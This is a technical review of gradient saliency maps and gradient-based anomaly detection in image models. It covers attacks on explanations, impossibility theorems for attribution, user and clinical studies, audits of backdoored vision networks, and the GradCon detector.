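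ReLU networks have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore study softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

The softplus function is a smooth version of ReLU with a parameter β. With a large β it is almost identical to ReLU, and a smaller β rounds off the kink. "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" proves that, in a network using softplus, the direction of the gradient can change between two nearby images with the same score by at most β times a constant times the distance between them, measured along the surface of images with that score. The constant depends on the network's weights.

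This bound also suggests defending the map by replacing ReLU with softplus when computing it. A β of about 1 largely restored the original maps, and the method needs only one forward and one backward pass. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but required more computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but that is considerably harder. However, the smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one that made the prediction. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead trains the network itself with softplus, weight decay and a penalty on curvature. The resulting maps were steadier, though accuracy fell slightly when β was below 5.

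It's also possible to alter the network instead of the images. Lerma and Lucas describe earlier work that fine-tuned a network to produce misleading maps without harming its accuracy. Their own change to VGG19 requires no training and leaves every probability the same, so comparing predictions can't reveal it. That change doesn't affect maps taken from probabilities, but fine-tuning can still affect them.

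A map that changes under attack may still describe the network correctly, because the manipulated gradient is the true gradient at the altered image. Shah and colleagues note that a correct explanation of an unstable model has to be unstable, and that a map that is the same for every image is stable but worthless. The attack shows that a gradient at one point may reveal little about the images right next to it.

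### What complete and linear methods can't tell

Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, rather than using the gradient at a single point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, because of this averaging, someone who sees only the attributions from such a method can't, in general, predict better than by guessing how the output responds when a feature changes near the present input.

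The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the (average) output at the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, for any model that is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different sets of other features.

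To state the result precisely, fix an input, one of its features and a range around that feature's value. Let $F_0$ be all the models whose output follows one curve as the feature varies within this range, and $F_1$ all those that follow another. The curves might be rising and falling, for example. A test *h* takes the attributions Φ and returns the probability of answering "$F_1$". For every such test,

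$$\inf_{f \in F_0} \big[ 1 - h(\Phi(f)) \big] + \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f)) \le 1$$

The two terms are the test's worst-case chances of being right about models in $F_0$ and in $F_1$. A coin flip makes each term 0.5, so their sum already reaches the limit of 1. The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range, and that the possible models include those that follow either curve inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

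The proof constructs two models with different behaviour and identical attributions. Suppose the feature's value is 1, the baseline is 0 and the range runs from 0.9 to 1.1. The first model is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at 0.9, and then falls as 2 − *x*. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness makes both attributions 1. But raising the feature from 1 increases the first output and lowers the second. The test receives the same attribution in both cases, so it has the same probability *q* of answering "falling". It is therefore right about the second model with probability *q* and about the first with probability 1 − *q*, which add up to 1.

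The same construction works for any two curves and any attribution, because one can bend the function between the range and the baseline as needed. Adding other features doesn't prevent this, since the models can be built not to use them, and linearity and completeness then give those features attributions of zero.

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means determining whether raising or lowering a feature, such as an applicant's credit score, would improve the outcome. The other is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether the output changes at all when someone alters a watermark on an X-ray. Because the input gradient isn't complete, the theorem doesn't apply to it. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but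 this guarantee doesn't extend to larger ones.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested both tasks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing almost everywhere. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, though, and few people use a heatmap to learn about a single pixel.

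### Rankings of correlated features

A more recent theorem concerns retraining the same kind of model. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ make identical predictions, but their gradients, (2, 1) and (1, 2), rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense in their theorem. The proof needs only the fact that two good models can order a pair of features differently. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof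 in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They address this by averaging the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties. In the example, averaging the two models' scores gives each input 1.5.

The theorem applies to rankings of features by their overall importance across retrained models. A heatmap can still be faithful to one fixed network on one image. But the theorem matters when such a heatmap is used as evidence about the data, because an equally accurate network might use different pixels.

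### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the network on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, they sample *n* values from the range and check whether the output changes for any of them. The test never raises a false alarm. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere, the chance of detecting it is

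$$1 - \left( 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta} \right)^n$$

where δ is the width of the range and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs detect the change with a probability of 92%.

The guarantee requires many more runs for harder questions. If *L* is 100 instead of 1, the output could change within a much narrower interval, and a 90% chance of detection takes about 575 runs. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and *L* = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

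A narrower question can take much less computation to answer. Shah and colleagues tested whether their networks relied on the square in BlockMNIST by blacking it out and running the networks again. The test took one extra forward pass per image and gave the answer that the gradient maps had obscured.

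## Whether maps help people find a model's flaws

Someone can black out a feature to test it only after suspecting it. Researchers often recommend gradient maps for the earlier step of discovering that a network relies on the wrong evidence. That evidence is usually a spurious signal, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

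### Flaws that maps have exposed

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps, so a person can inspect the unusual groups without first suspecting a particular flaw. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) credits SpRAy with revealing that a well-known classifier recognized horses partly by photographers' watermarks. But SpRAy works only for flaws that make the heatmaps highlight similar places in many images, and a person still has to judge whether an unusual group reflects a flaw.

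In other cases, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network that recognized wolves by the snow behind them. The researchers who exposed this flaw had chosen the training photographs to produce it, and they used LIME instead of gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues tested their doctor and nurse classifier on images with equal numbers of men and women, which suggests they already suspected a gender bias. Another network detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, which may not affect any particular part of the image that a heatmap could highlight.

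Unsuspected flaws are harder to find because most images may not contain the spurious signal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that maps of those images can look valid. If 1% of a dataset's images have a watermark, there is an 82% chance that 20 randomly chosen maps will include no watermarked images. It takes about 300 maps to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

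### An audit with planted anomalies

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether explanations look different when a network has a known anomaly. They compared 24 anomalous versions of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with 12 normal ones that differed only in the random seed used for training. Ten of the anomalous networks had learned from noisy images, adversarial examples or images with altered textures, which usually lowered their accuracy noticeably. The other 14 had subtler anomalies:

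- Six had a backdoor, a pattern of pixels that makes the network misclassify any image containing it.
- Four had learned from images with the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. The number appeared on 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images.
- Three had never seen images from one of the 1,000 classes.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

The audit covered four gradient methods and Caricatures, a form of feature visualization. A caricature is an image optimized to make one layer of the network respond as it does to the original photograph, but more strongly.

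To score an explanation *z*, Denain and Steinhardt compared it with the normal networks' explanations $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ of the same photograph:

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{12} \sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{1}{66} \sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here *d* is a measure of visual difference that roughly matches human judgments. If the explanation differs from the normal ones by 0.3 on average, and they differ from each other by 0.2, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 random ImageNet photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every normal network. The numbers of networks detected were:

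| Anomaly | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, adversarial examples or altered textures | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method detected the missing classes or the blurred faces. Most methods also missed most of the networks that had learned from printed class numbers, which is the kind of flaw people hope to catch with maps. Integrated Gradients detected all four of those networks but only one of the six backdoors.

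The results were better when the images contained the trigger. In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt scored, for each network, 40 ordinary images and 40 on which it behaved abnormally, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. All four gradient methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 for every backdoor. For the network trained on blurred faces, they reached 0.76 to 0.87 on photographs of harmonica players, whose instruments the blurring had often hidden. So the maps reflect some flaws that nobody could detect from random photographs. Printed class numbers remained difficult. Grad-CAM was close to chance for all four networks, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 for three of them but 0.42 for the one trained with a number on every image.

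This was an easy test, as Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge. Software compared each network with 12 nearly identical normal ones, whereas a person usually has nothing to compare a network with, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

### Spurious signals that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays (for estimating bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with that signal. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

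They then made maps of images with the tag and measured how closely each resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The structural similarity scores, where 1 is identical, were:

| Method | Hands: network relies on the tag | Hands: network ignores the tag | Dogs: network relies on the tag | Dogs: network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
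| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dogs, the maps looked almost the same in both cases, so a bright tag on a heatmap is weak evidence of a flaw. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may see only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that spurious and normal networks produced for such images and concluded that the maps don't reveal the flaw, but their numbers are less clear. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, so the other methods' maps did differ. However, noisy maps differ between any two networks, and unlike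 Denain and Steinhardt's score, this one doesn't separate the effect of the flaw from ordinary variation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious signals.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. Only some of them knew that it might rely on spurious signals. When it did, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not people knew of this risk. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew of the risk and saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

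### Predicting what a classifier will do

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. Of the 47 studies that compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can have several outcomes. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

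Maps helped most consistently with detecting bugs and biases, so the review is more favourable to them than the two audits are. But in two of the successful studies, people who saw maps became less likely to recommend a biased model but did not fully reject it. Researchers had also deliberately introduced biases in almost a quarter of the 68 studies, and these may be easier to see than biases that arise naturally.

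Müller describes three experiments in which people had to predict a classifier's output. Maps helped when the classifier was biased and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaves. They didn't help when the classifier often confused similar classes, probably because its maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. People predicted its output less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none.

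*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found that people had trouble predicting a classifier's errors. Participants predicted its output significantly better with maps. But they did worse than chance when the classifier was wrong, correctly predicting only 46.9% of the cases in which it reported an object that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one.

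### Agreement with radiologists

A map is plausible if it marks what an expert would mark, faithful if it marks what the model's output depends on, and useful if people make better decisions with it. Medical papers often present evidence that maps are plausible as though it established that they are also faithful and useful. In *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the ratings don't show whether the maps would expose an error.

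More systematic comparisons have found lower agreement. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven kinds of map with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often, on average, than a point chosen by other radiologists. For medical devices such as tubes, the classifier's AUROC was 0.969, but the brightest point was inside the outline only 35.7% of the time.

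*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026) reported a similar gap on 520 findings. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding's outline in 57.5% of cases for a DenseNet and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The DenseNet's maps located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital, but the heart is an easy target because it is large and always in roughly the same place.

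Radiologists' gaze is an unreliable standard for judging saliency maps. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found correlations of 0.19 to 0.44 between Grad-CAM maps and a radiologist's gaze, compared with 0.63 between radiologists. But people tend to look at the middle of an X-ray, and after a correction for this, the agreement between radiologists fell to 0.03.

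Poor agreement with radiologists has two possible causes, which Saporta and colleagues couldn't separate. The classifier may rely on the wrong region and the map may show this correctly, or the map may misrepresent a classifier that relies on the right region. Good agreement is also ambiguous. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested PACE, which multiplies a classifier's map by information that the classifier never uses. The resulting maps were more plausible, in that they agreed better with radiologists' boxes when the required overlap was small. But they were less faithful to the classifier, because on all three architectures they agreed less well with how covering parts of the image changed its output.

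### Whether maps improve diagnoses

The most direct test gave clinicians a flawed model whose maps showed the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. One of the flawed models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

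The flawed models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A model with no planted flaw raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. So clinicians can see a map that highlights the wrong evidence and still follow the model's prediction.

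Later results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, also from 2026, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. But they always read the 912 images without maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing each image twice.

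More elaborate explanations have not been consistently better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that adding explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning to AI predictions did not significantly improve the accuracy of 116 clinicians. A 2025 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% among 76 dermatologists, although 20 of them did worse.

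### Maps as prompts for experiments

Defenders of gradient maps can accept most of these results, because the maps take little compute and can be useful even if they are often wrong, as long as someone tests what they suggest. Professional developers interviewed in studies that Müller reviewed use maps to form hypotheses about which features a network relies on, and then check those hypotheses. But some of them stopped looking for further bugs once a few maps seemed to confirm their first idea.

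Developers can also use the check that Adebayo and colleagues ran on their own networks to test whether a flaw suggested by a map is real. Suppose a map suggests that a network recognizes horses by a watermark. The developer can paste the watermark onto 200 photographs that the network doesn't classify as horses. If 170 of the predictions change to "horse", the network relies on the watermark. If only two change, it probably doesn't. This test takes 200 forward passes and follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to query the network directly.

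Such a check can correct a false alarm but can't reveal a flaw that no map suggested, so the choice of images matters as much as the choice of method. In Denain and Steinhardt's study, maps of pictures of harmonica players showed the effects of blurred faces, but maps of random photographs did not. Developers are therefore more likely to notice a flaw if they start with images the network misclassified or classes on which it does unusually badly.

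## Weight gradients as a signature of anomalous images

A person has to interpret a heatmap, but an anomaly detector flags unusual images automatically. Most detectors rely on activations, the values computed in the forward pass, which show how much of an image matches what the network has learned. Kwon and colleagues proposed using weight gradients, which show how the network would have to change to represent the image.

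### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

Their detector builds on an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called latent values, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. If all the training images are normal, the autoencoder should reconstruct new normal images well and anomalies badly, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. For example, an autoencoder trained only on the digit 0 can reproduce the curves at the top and bottom of a 5 but not the straight strokes between them.

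However, nothing in the training penalizes an accurate reconstruction of an anomaly. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. For example, an autoencoder trained on the normal points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) learns the diagonal line through them, so it also reconstructs (1000, 1000) without error.

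Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and then searched for an anomaly that it reconstructs well. They found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. The problem appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, so a detector that works in one test may still miss such anomalies.

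Anomalies can also be easier to reconstruct than normal images. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on sharp photographs. It reconstructed strongly blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones, because it had mostly learned to reproduce coarse structure. The blurred photographs therefore got lower anomaly scores than the sharp ones, even though they were the anomalies.

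### What the weight gradient adds

A tiny autoencoder shows what a gradient can add to the error. Its images have two pixels, and in normal images the second pixel is always 0. The encoder keeps the first pixel as its only latent value, *z*, and the decoder multiplies *z* by the weights φ = (1, 0). With the summed squared error as the loss, the gradient for the decoder's weights is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \varphi} \| x - z\varphi \|^2 = -2z\,(x - z\varphi)$$

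| Image | Latent value | Reconstruction | Error | Decoder gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), normal | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, −4) |
| (2, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| (100, 0) | 100 | (100, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The images (2, 1) and (2, −1) have the same latent value, reconstruction and error, but opposite gradients. All the images this decoder can produce lie on a horizontal line. Training moves weights against the gradient, so a training step on (2, 1) would tilt the line up towards that image, and a step on (2, −1) would tilt it down.

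Kwon and colleagues describe larger autoencoders in the same way. The reconstructions form a surface, called a manifold, in the space of images. An anomaly lies off the surface. Its reconstruction error measures how far off it is, and its weight gradient shows how the surface would have to move to include it. Kwon and colleagues draw the surface as a flat plane for simplicity. The picture is only an analogy for a deep network, because a weight gradient has one entry per weight and is not itself a direction in the space of images.

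The gradient misses the anomalies in the last two rows of the table. The image (0, 1) doesn't activate the latent unit, so changing the decoder's weights would have no effect on its reconstruction. The image (100, 0) has no reconstruction error, which makes every weight gradient zero in any autoencoder with a squared error. Gradients therefore can't reveal the perfectly reconstructed anomalies in Bouman and Heskes's proof. They can help only if some error remains and its gradient is distinctive.

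### An earlier use: judging image quality

The same research group had first used these gradients to measure how badly an image is distorted. In *Distorted Representation Space Characterization Through Backpropagated Gradients*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2019) used a sparse autoencoder, in which most latent values are close to zero. They projected an original image and its distorted copy onto the decoder's gradients and used the rank correlation between the two projections as a quality score.

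They compared this score with human ratings in two collections of distorted images, MULTI-LIVE and TID2013. The most informative comparison is with UNIQUE, which uses the activations of the same type of autoencoder. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.887 for gradients and 0.867 for UNIQUE on MULTI-LIVE, and 0.865 and 0.860 on TID2013. Neither difference was statistically significant. The linear correlation was significantly higher for gradients on MULTI-LIVE (0.908 against 0.872), but not on TID2013. So gradients worked at least as well as activations here, but usually not much better.

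### The Fisher score and the Fisher kernel

For anomaly detection, Kwon and colleagues also give a statistical argument. They treat the decoder as a probability model that predicts each pixel's value and assumes that deviations from the prediction follow a bell curve. The log-likelihood of an image *x* is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives it. Its gradient with respect to the decoder's weights φ is called the Fisher score:

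$$U(x) = \nabla_\varphi \log P_\varphi(x \mid z)$$

The Fisher information matrix *F* records how large these scores typically are and how their entries vary together. The Fisher kernel uses it to compare two images:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[ U(x)\, U(x)^\top \big], \qquad K(x_i, x_j) = U(x_i)^\top F^{-1}\, U(x_j)$$

Multiplying by the inverse of *F* prevents weights that always have large gradients from dominating the comparison.

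Suppose a model is a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 2, and its only parameter is the mean, currently 0. The Fisher score of a value *x* is then *x*/4, and *F* is 1/4. For *x* = 6, the score is 1.5 and the kernel of *x* with itself is 1.5² ÷ (1/4) = 9. This is the square of 3, the number of standard deviations between 6 and the mean. The kernel between 6 and −6 is −9, because the two values would move the mean in opposite directions.

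Some parts of this argument are mathematically certain. Under the bell-curve assumption, minimizing the squared error is the same as maximizing the log-likelihood, so the gradient of the reconstruction error is the Fisher score times a negative constant. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the score doesn't depend on how the data is encoded. For example, converting an image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changes its likelihood but not its score.

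The most important step for anomaly detection, the claim that anomalies have scores unlike those of normal images, is an intuition that no theorem establishes. Kwon and colleagues write that, ideally, the kernel between a training image and an anomaly should be larger than the kernel between a training image and a normal one, but they don't prove that it is. The kernel is an inner product, which usually grows as two gradients become more similar, yet their detector treats low similarity as the sign of an anomaly.

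The detector doesn't compute the Fisher matrix either. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, and Dauncey and colleagues estimate that storing it for their model of about 44 million parameters would take 7,700 terabytes. So the theory motivates using weight gradients but doesn't lead to the detector's formula.

### How GradCon works

The detector is called GradCon, short for gradient constraint. It trains an autoencoder on normal images so that their gradients point in similar directions, and then looks for images whose gradients point elsewhere. Each training step has four parts:

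1. Reconstruct the training images and compute the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Backpropagate the error to get the gradient $g_i$ for each decoder layer *i*, without updating the weights yet.
3. Compare $g_i$ with $\bar g_i$, the average of that layer's gradients over all earlier training steps, and average the result over the layers.
4. Add this gradient loss to the reconstruction error and update the weights to reduce the total.

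The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The gradient loss and the total loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{grad} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\bar g_i \cdot g_i}{\|\bar g_i\|\,\|g_i\|}, \qquad J = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{grad}$$

with *n* decoder layers and α = 0.03. The weight α is small so that training can first concentrate on reconstruction. The encoder has no such constraint.

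GradCon tests a new image by computing the same two quantities and combining them in the anomaly score $\mathcal{L} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{grad}$. Kwon and colleagues set β to 4α, or 0.12, because the gradient loss was often the better detector.

Suppose the decoder has one layer with two weights, and the average training gradient is (4, 3). One image has the gradient (3, 4) and another has (−4, 3), and both have a reconstruction error of 0.05. Their cosine similarities with the average gradient are 24/25 = 0.96 and −7/25 = −0.28. The anomaly scores are 0.05 − 0.12·0.96 = −0.065 and 0.05 + 0.12·0.28 = 0.084, so the second image looks more anomalous even though the errors are equal.

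Dauncey and colleagues object to using gradient direction to detect anomalies. Near the end of training, the gradients of normal images are small and point in many directions. Over images drawn from the model itself, they average exactly zero, so there is no typical direction to compare with. GradCon partly avoids this problem because its loss rewards aligned gradients and its average includes gradients from the start of training. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the sum of all past gradients is proportional to the total change in the weights, with the opposite sign. A normal image is then roughly one that would move the weights further in the direction they have already moved.

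Dauncey and colleagues instead use the size of the gradient in each layer. They fit a bell curve to the logarithm of each layer's gradient size on normal images, then score a new image by adding up how unusual its gradient size is in each layer. They tested this on other kinds of generative model and did not compare it with GradCon. With a model trained on photographs of faces, the method detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.946, but with a model trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting faces was 0.516, close to chance. The method also worked badly with a VAE that generated poor images, and Dauncey and colleagues conclude that the quality of the underlying model matters most.

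### Results on photographs and digits

GradCon's main test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Kwon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one class, such as cars, and tested it on new images of that class mixed with an equal number from the other nine. They repeated this for every class. The average AUROCs were:

| Training | Reconstruction error | Latent loss | Gradient loss |
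|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.564 | n/a | n/a |
| Autoencoder with gradient constraint | 0.554 | n/a | 0.661 |
| VAE | 0.526 | 0.583 | n/a |
| VAE with gradient constraint | 0.528 | 0.550 | 0.647 |

The latent loss measures how far a VAE's latent values are from the required bell curve. The gradient loss clearly beat both other scores. Combining it with the reconstruction error, as GradCon does, raised the average only slightly, from 0.661 to 0.664. The best competing method, OCGAN, which trains an autoencoder against networks that try to tell its output from real images, reached 0.657.

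The improvement over the ordinary autoencoder was uneven. The score for cars rose from 0.353 to 0.619 and for trucks from 0.390 to 0.709, and these two classes account for 60% of the total gain. Scores for birds, cats and dogs fell slightly. The gradient loss helped most where reconstruction error had done worse than guessing, which happened because the autoencoder reconstructed other objects better than the vehicles it was trained on.

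On MNIST's handwritten digits, GradCon scored 0.973, just behind the two best methods at 0.975. On pictures of clothing, it scored 0.934, against 0.933 for its closest rival, GPND. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

GradCon's clearest practical advantage was its small size. Its autoencoder has 230,721 parameters, while three of the competing methods have between 6.3 and 13.7 million. GradCon took 3.08 milliseconds per image, including the backward pass, compared with 5.72 for GPND.

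### Traffic signs in bad conditions

Anomalies can also be familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Kwon and colleagues trained on clear pictures of traffic signs and tested on the same kinds of sign with eight problems, such as rain, haze, blur or a dirty lens, each at five levels of severity. The gradient loss gave the best results except in light to moderate snow, where the constrained autoencoder's reconstruction error did better. In an earlier version of the work, *Characterizing Missing Information in Deep Networks Using Backpropagated Gradients*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) reported that gradients had an average advantage of 0.361 over activations.

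Part of this advantage comes from a weak baseline. In rain, the gradient loss beat the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error by 0.612, so the reconstruction error scored at most 0.388, which is worse than guessing. Treating a low error as a sign of an anomaly would have raised that score to at least 0.612, although nobody could know in advance when to do this.

Kwon and colleagues also tested each decoder layer on its own:

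| Condition | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Exposure | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.891 |
| Snow | 0.677 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.693 | 0.702 |

Combining the gradients from all layers worked best in every case. On CIFAR-10, the first two layers contributed most, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to their closeness to the latent values, where the network represents whole objects. They expected the last layer to matter more for bad conditions, which alter edges and colours. It beat the middle layers, but the first layer was still the best single layer for dirty lenses and exposure, so the layers' roles are not as distinct as this explanation suggests.

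*Gradients as Uncertainty* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2023) describes a later project in which researchers trained GradCon on healthy retinal scans and used the anomaly score to estimate how severe a patient's disease was. They then used these estimates to select similar and dissimilar scans for training another network to recognize signs of disease.

### Is it the gradient or the constraint?

GradCon adds a constraint to training and also changes the anomaly score. The constraint did not improve the autoencoder itself, since its reconstruction error became a slightly worse detector (0.554 instead of 0.564). The improvement therefore comes from the gradient loss, but the CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't include the gradient loss of an autoencoder trained without the constraint. We therefore can't tell whether gradients already separate normal images from anomalies or whether the constraint creates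 the separation.

Another experiment by the same group comes closer to an answer. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Detection through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, used a VAE trained without the constraint. They trained three small classifiers to detect anomalies, one from the reconstruction errors, one from the latent losses and one from the gradients of the decoder's first layer. As they had no real anomalies for training, they used normal images with added noise. The average AUROCs were:

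| Information given to the classifier | MNIST | Pictures of clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction errors | 0.230 | 0.818 | 0.542 |
| Latent losses | 0.718 | 0.741 | 0.562 |
| Gradients | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.582 |

Gradients scored highest on all three datasets, but their large lead on MNIST is misleading because the competing score of 0.230 is far worse than guessing. A classifier that learns to recognize noise may be little use for recognizing an unfamiliar digit. In the GradCon comparison, a VAE reached 0.970 on MNIST without using gradients or noisy training images.

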